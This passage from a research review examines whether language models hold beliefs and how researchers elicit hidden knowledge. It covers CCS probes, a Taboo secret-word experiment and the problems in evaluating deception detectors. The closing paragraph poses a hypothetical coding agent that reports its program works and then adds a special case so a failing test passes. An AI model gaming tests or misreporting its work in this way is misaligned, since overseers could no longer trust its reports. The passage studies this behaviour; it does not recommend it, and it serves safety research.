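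| Probe | Training examples | Gap recovered, % |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, both versions of each question | Alice, easy | 75 |
| Labelled, question only | Alice, easy | 68 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54 |
| CCS | All of Alice's and Bob's | 15 |

CCS got much worse when trained on everything, including questions too hard for people to label, even though it needs no labels and so should have benefited from the extra data. This may be because mixing the two speakers introduces a prominent new feature, as the added opinions did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. In Mistral 7B, CCS also recovered none of the gap when the prompts varied in wording, while the best labelled method still recovered 83%.

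The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Probes on the middle layers usually continued to give the right answer in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to the answer Bob would give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe nearly matched its best performance on Alice's prompts. They could choose this layer without seeing any of Bob's prompts.

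These results show that a probe can recover the right answer from a model's internal representations even when the model gives a wrong one. But the researchers knew the right answers, and a well-informed person could have worked out most of them. A probe that reported what such a person would conclude would have scored just as well, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe was a direct translator or a human simulator.

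### Secret words and second personalities

More recent work tests whether researchers can extract something a model has learned to hide. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a version of Taboo in which it gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The word didn't appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by translating its activations into words. There is little doubt that this knowledge was the model's own, since no human source had stated the secret. But a secret word is a much simpler target than a belief about a disputed fact.

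*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first one knows, whereas other methods train a separate decoder to interpret the model's activations. The second persona has direct access to the model's internal states. But it is also another character, and if its training examples come from people, it could learn to report what people expect to find.

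Research on methods that don't need labels has continued despite the problems with CCS. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe an algorithm that elicits skills from a pre-trained model without human labels. It did as well as training on human labels on TruthfulQA and on checking mathematical solutions. An assistant trained this way from the Claude Haiku 3.5 base model did better than a similar one trained with human supervision. These practical results are much stronger than those of CCS. However, a human simulator would also match human labels on questions that humans can answer.

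### Average first, then adjust?

In online discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' paper, one reader proposed that a base model forms something like a Bayesian average of human opinion on a question in about the first half of its layers, then adjusts it in the later layers for whoever seems to be speaking. If so, researchers could read the average from the middle layers and study the adjustment separately.

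The town example shows how this could work. With 70% of the documents behind 1820, the odds in favour of that date are 7 to 3. When the prompt is in metric units, which source B uses nine times as often as source A does, the later layers have to divide these odds by nine. In logarithms, the calculation is

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}-\ln 9\approx 0.85-2.20=-1.35$$

which is a 21% chance of 1820. The mixture formula gives the same answer, as it left 79% for 1850. So a model that averages and then adjusts can produce exactly the same text as one that identifies the speaker first and then looks up what that speaker believes. Only the layers in between can tell them apart. If the model averages first, a probe on the middle layers should give 1820 a 70% chance whatever units the prompt uses, and the effect of the units should appear later.

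Mallen and colleagues' results fit this order of events, since the middle layers tracked the same answer for both speakers and the later layers sometimes followed Bob. But the signal they found tracked the right answer, and they didn't compare it with average opinion. On hard sums, there may be no recorded opinion to average. The researchers also taught Bob's mistakes to models that could already answer many of the questions, so the models may well have learned them as a correction in the later layers. The results might differ for a speaker the model learned about in pre-training.

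Some of Mallen and colleagues' evidence also suggests that the middle layers represent more than one view. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts didn't simply switch to tracking the model's output when Alice was speaking, which suggests that Bob's answer was still available. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic model likewise computed both groups' answers before giving one.

Other results fit the proposal poorly. When Pham and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on conflicting biographies, the competing answers gained probability only in about the last eight layers. If the model had averaged them early, both should have shown from the start. In stories about characters with different beliefs, Llama-3-70B used the character's identity to select which answer to retrieve, and there was no sign of an average before that step. However, those beliefs came from the prompt, while the proposal is about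 opinions learned in training.

The reader later accepted that "average" was too crude, because a large model could infer things from its training data that no human had written. This changes the proposal's prediction. If most documents give 1820 but the survey implies they are wrong, a plain average favours 1820, while a model that weighs all the evidence could favour 1850. Researchers could test this by training a model on such a corpus and reading its middle layers under different speakers.

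### Does a base model believe anything?

The case against is Andreas's argument that the beliefs belong to the authors the model simulates. If a base model has no opinion of its own, searching for a direct translator in it is hopeless, because there is nothing to translate.

The main argument on the other side is that predicting text requires a notion of reality separate from anyone's beliefs. Suppose everyone in a story sets out to cross a bridge that a flood washed away overnight. They all believe the bridge is there, but in the next paragraph they will probably be stranded on the bank. Keeping one account of how things are and treating each person's view as a departure from it should be easier for a model than learning a separate world for every speaker.

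This argument is convincing for stories, where the text eventually shows who was right, but less so for the town's founding date. If no document ever corrects source A, internally representing 1850 as the true date does not improve a model's predictions.

Another way to look for shared knowledge is to have a model simulate people. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) calls it "knowledge leakage" when facts that a simulated survey respondent couldn't know affect the respondent's answers. The paper measures leakage by having a persona rate each item and a matched twin that the model has no detectable knowledge of. Leakage across many personas would suggest that they draw on a common store. But a misconception could leak just as a fact could, so the common store might contain only what most people think.

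### A single number behind sixteen answers

After post-training, the assistant is a more obvious candidate for the holder of a belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether it makes sense to describe such models as having beliefs. They checked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict its answers to differently worded questions about the same case.

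The cases involved whether to test a patient for kidney disease, which player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments had turned out. For each case, the researchers used 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. For decisions with a stated threshold $\tau$, they used

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{act})=\alpha+\beta\left[\operatorname{logit}(z)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau)\right]$$

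Here $z$ is the inferred degree of belief and $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=0$, $\beta=2$, and a model has a 60% belief that a patient is ill. If it is told to test anyone with at least a one in three chance of illness, it should order the test 90% of the time. If the threshold is two in three, it should do so 36% of the time.

The most capable models behaved much like this. Across the three subjects, the inferred belief put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models were harder to predict. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement, so these models didn't seem to use one view to give probabilities and another to make decisions.

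This is good evidence that capable models act on something belief-like within a given context, but it doesn't show where the belief comes from. A model that pooled its sources would also arrive at a single number, and so would one that played the same character in all 16 prompts. As with CCS, consistency is not enough to identify the model's own view.

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole or to one conversation. They let a model begin reasoning, split it into copies that continued separately, and compared the copies' beliefs. Beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so two conversations with the same model could end with different beliefs.

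Further training can make a character hold its beliefs more firmly. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B defended the false beliefs of its historical personas 62% of the time after character training, compared with 14% after ordinary persona finetuning, and reasoned from them 70% versus 35% of the time. The truth signal changed much less, so the more thoroughly trained character meets the behavioural criteria for belief fairly well but the internal one only partly. The same could be true of the assistant, but its views are harder to distinguish from expert opinion because the two mostly agree.

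### When Gemini is told that it is Qwen

A deception detector has to catch models that say what they don't believe, so testing the detector requires examples in which the model's belief is known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are scarce. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one context, assume the model still holds it in another, and count any contradiction as a lie.

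Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. For comparison, they used prompts from a popular honesty benchmark, one of which casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility. After those prompts, the model almost always said it was Gemini when told to stop role-playing and describe itself.

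The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its false answers were honest mistakes. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and neither did prompts with much less plausible characters, which suggests that Gemini wasn't just following instructions. A model can't easily check which company made it, so this may be an unusually easy belief to change. The truth signal that reversed during Gemma's conversation about consciousness is similarly hard to interpret, since the reversal could reflect a changed belief or a role.

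Finetuning a known belief into a model doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief, and they have only the same tests to check with. Asking the model repeatedly in different words usually works, except when the model lies consistently, which is the case the detector is meant for.

Smith and colleagues also explain why this is harder than working out what an animal believes. If we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can often infer what it believes. A dog that wants food and runs to the kitchen presumably thinks there is food there. With a language model, we are also unsure of its goals. A model that answers "1820" might believe that date and aim to be accurate, or it might favour 1850 but aim to match the user's textbook. In conversation, nearly everything a model does is make statements, so there is little other behaviour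 to check them against.

They are more hopeful about agents, which edit files and run programs as well as talk. If a coding agent reports that its program works but then adds a special case to make a failing test pass, the edit is some evidence that it didn't believe the report. But realistic tasks also allow more explanations, including a habit picked up in training, and Smith and colleagues warn that apparent deception in such settings is often at least as hard to label.
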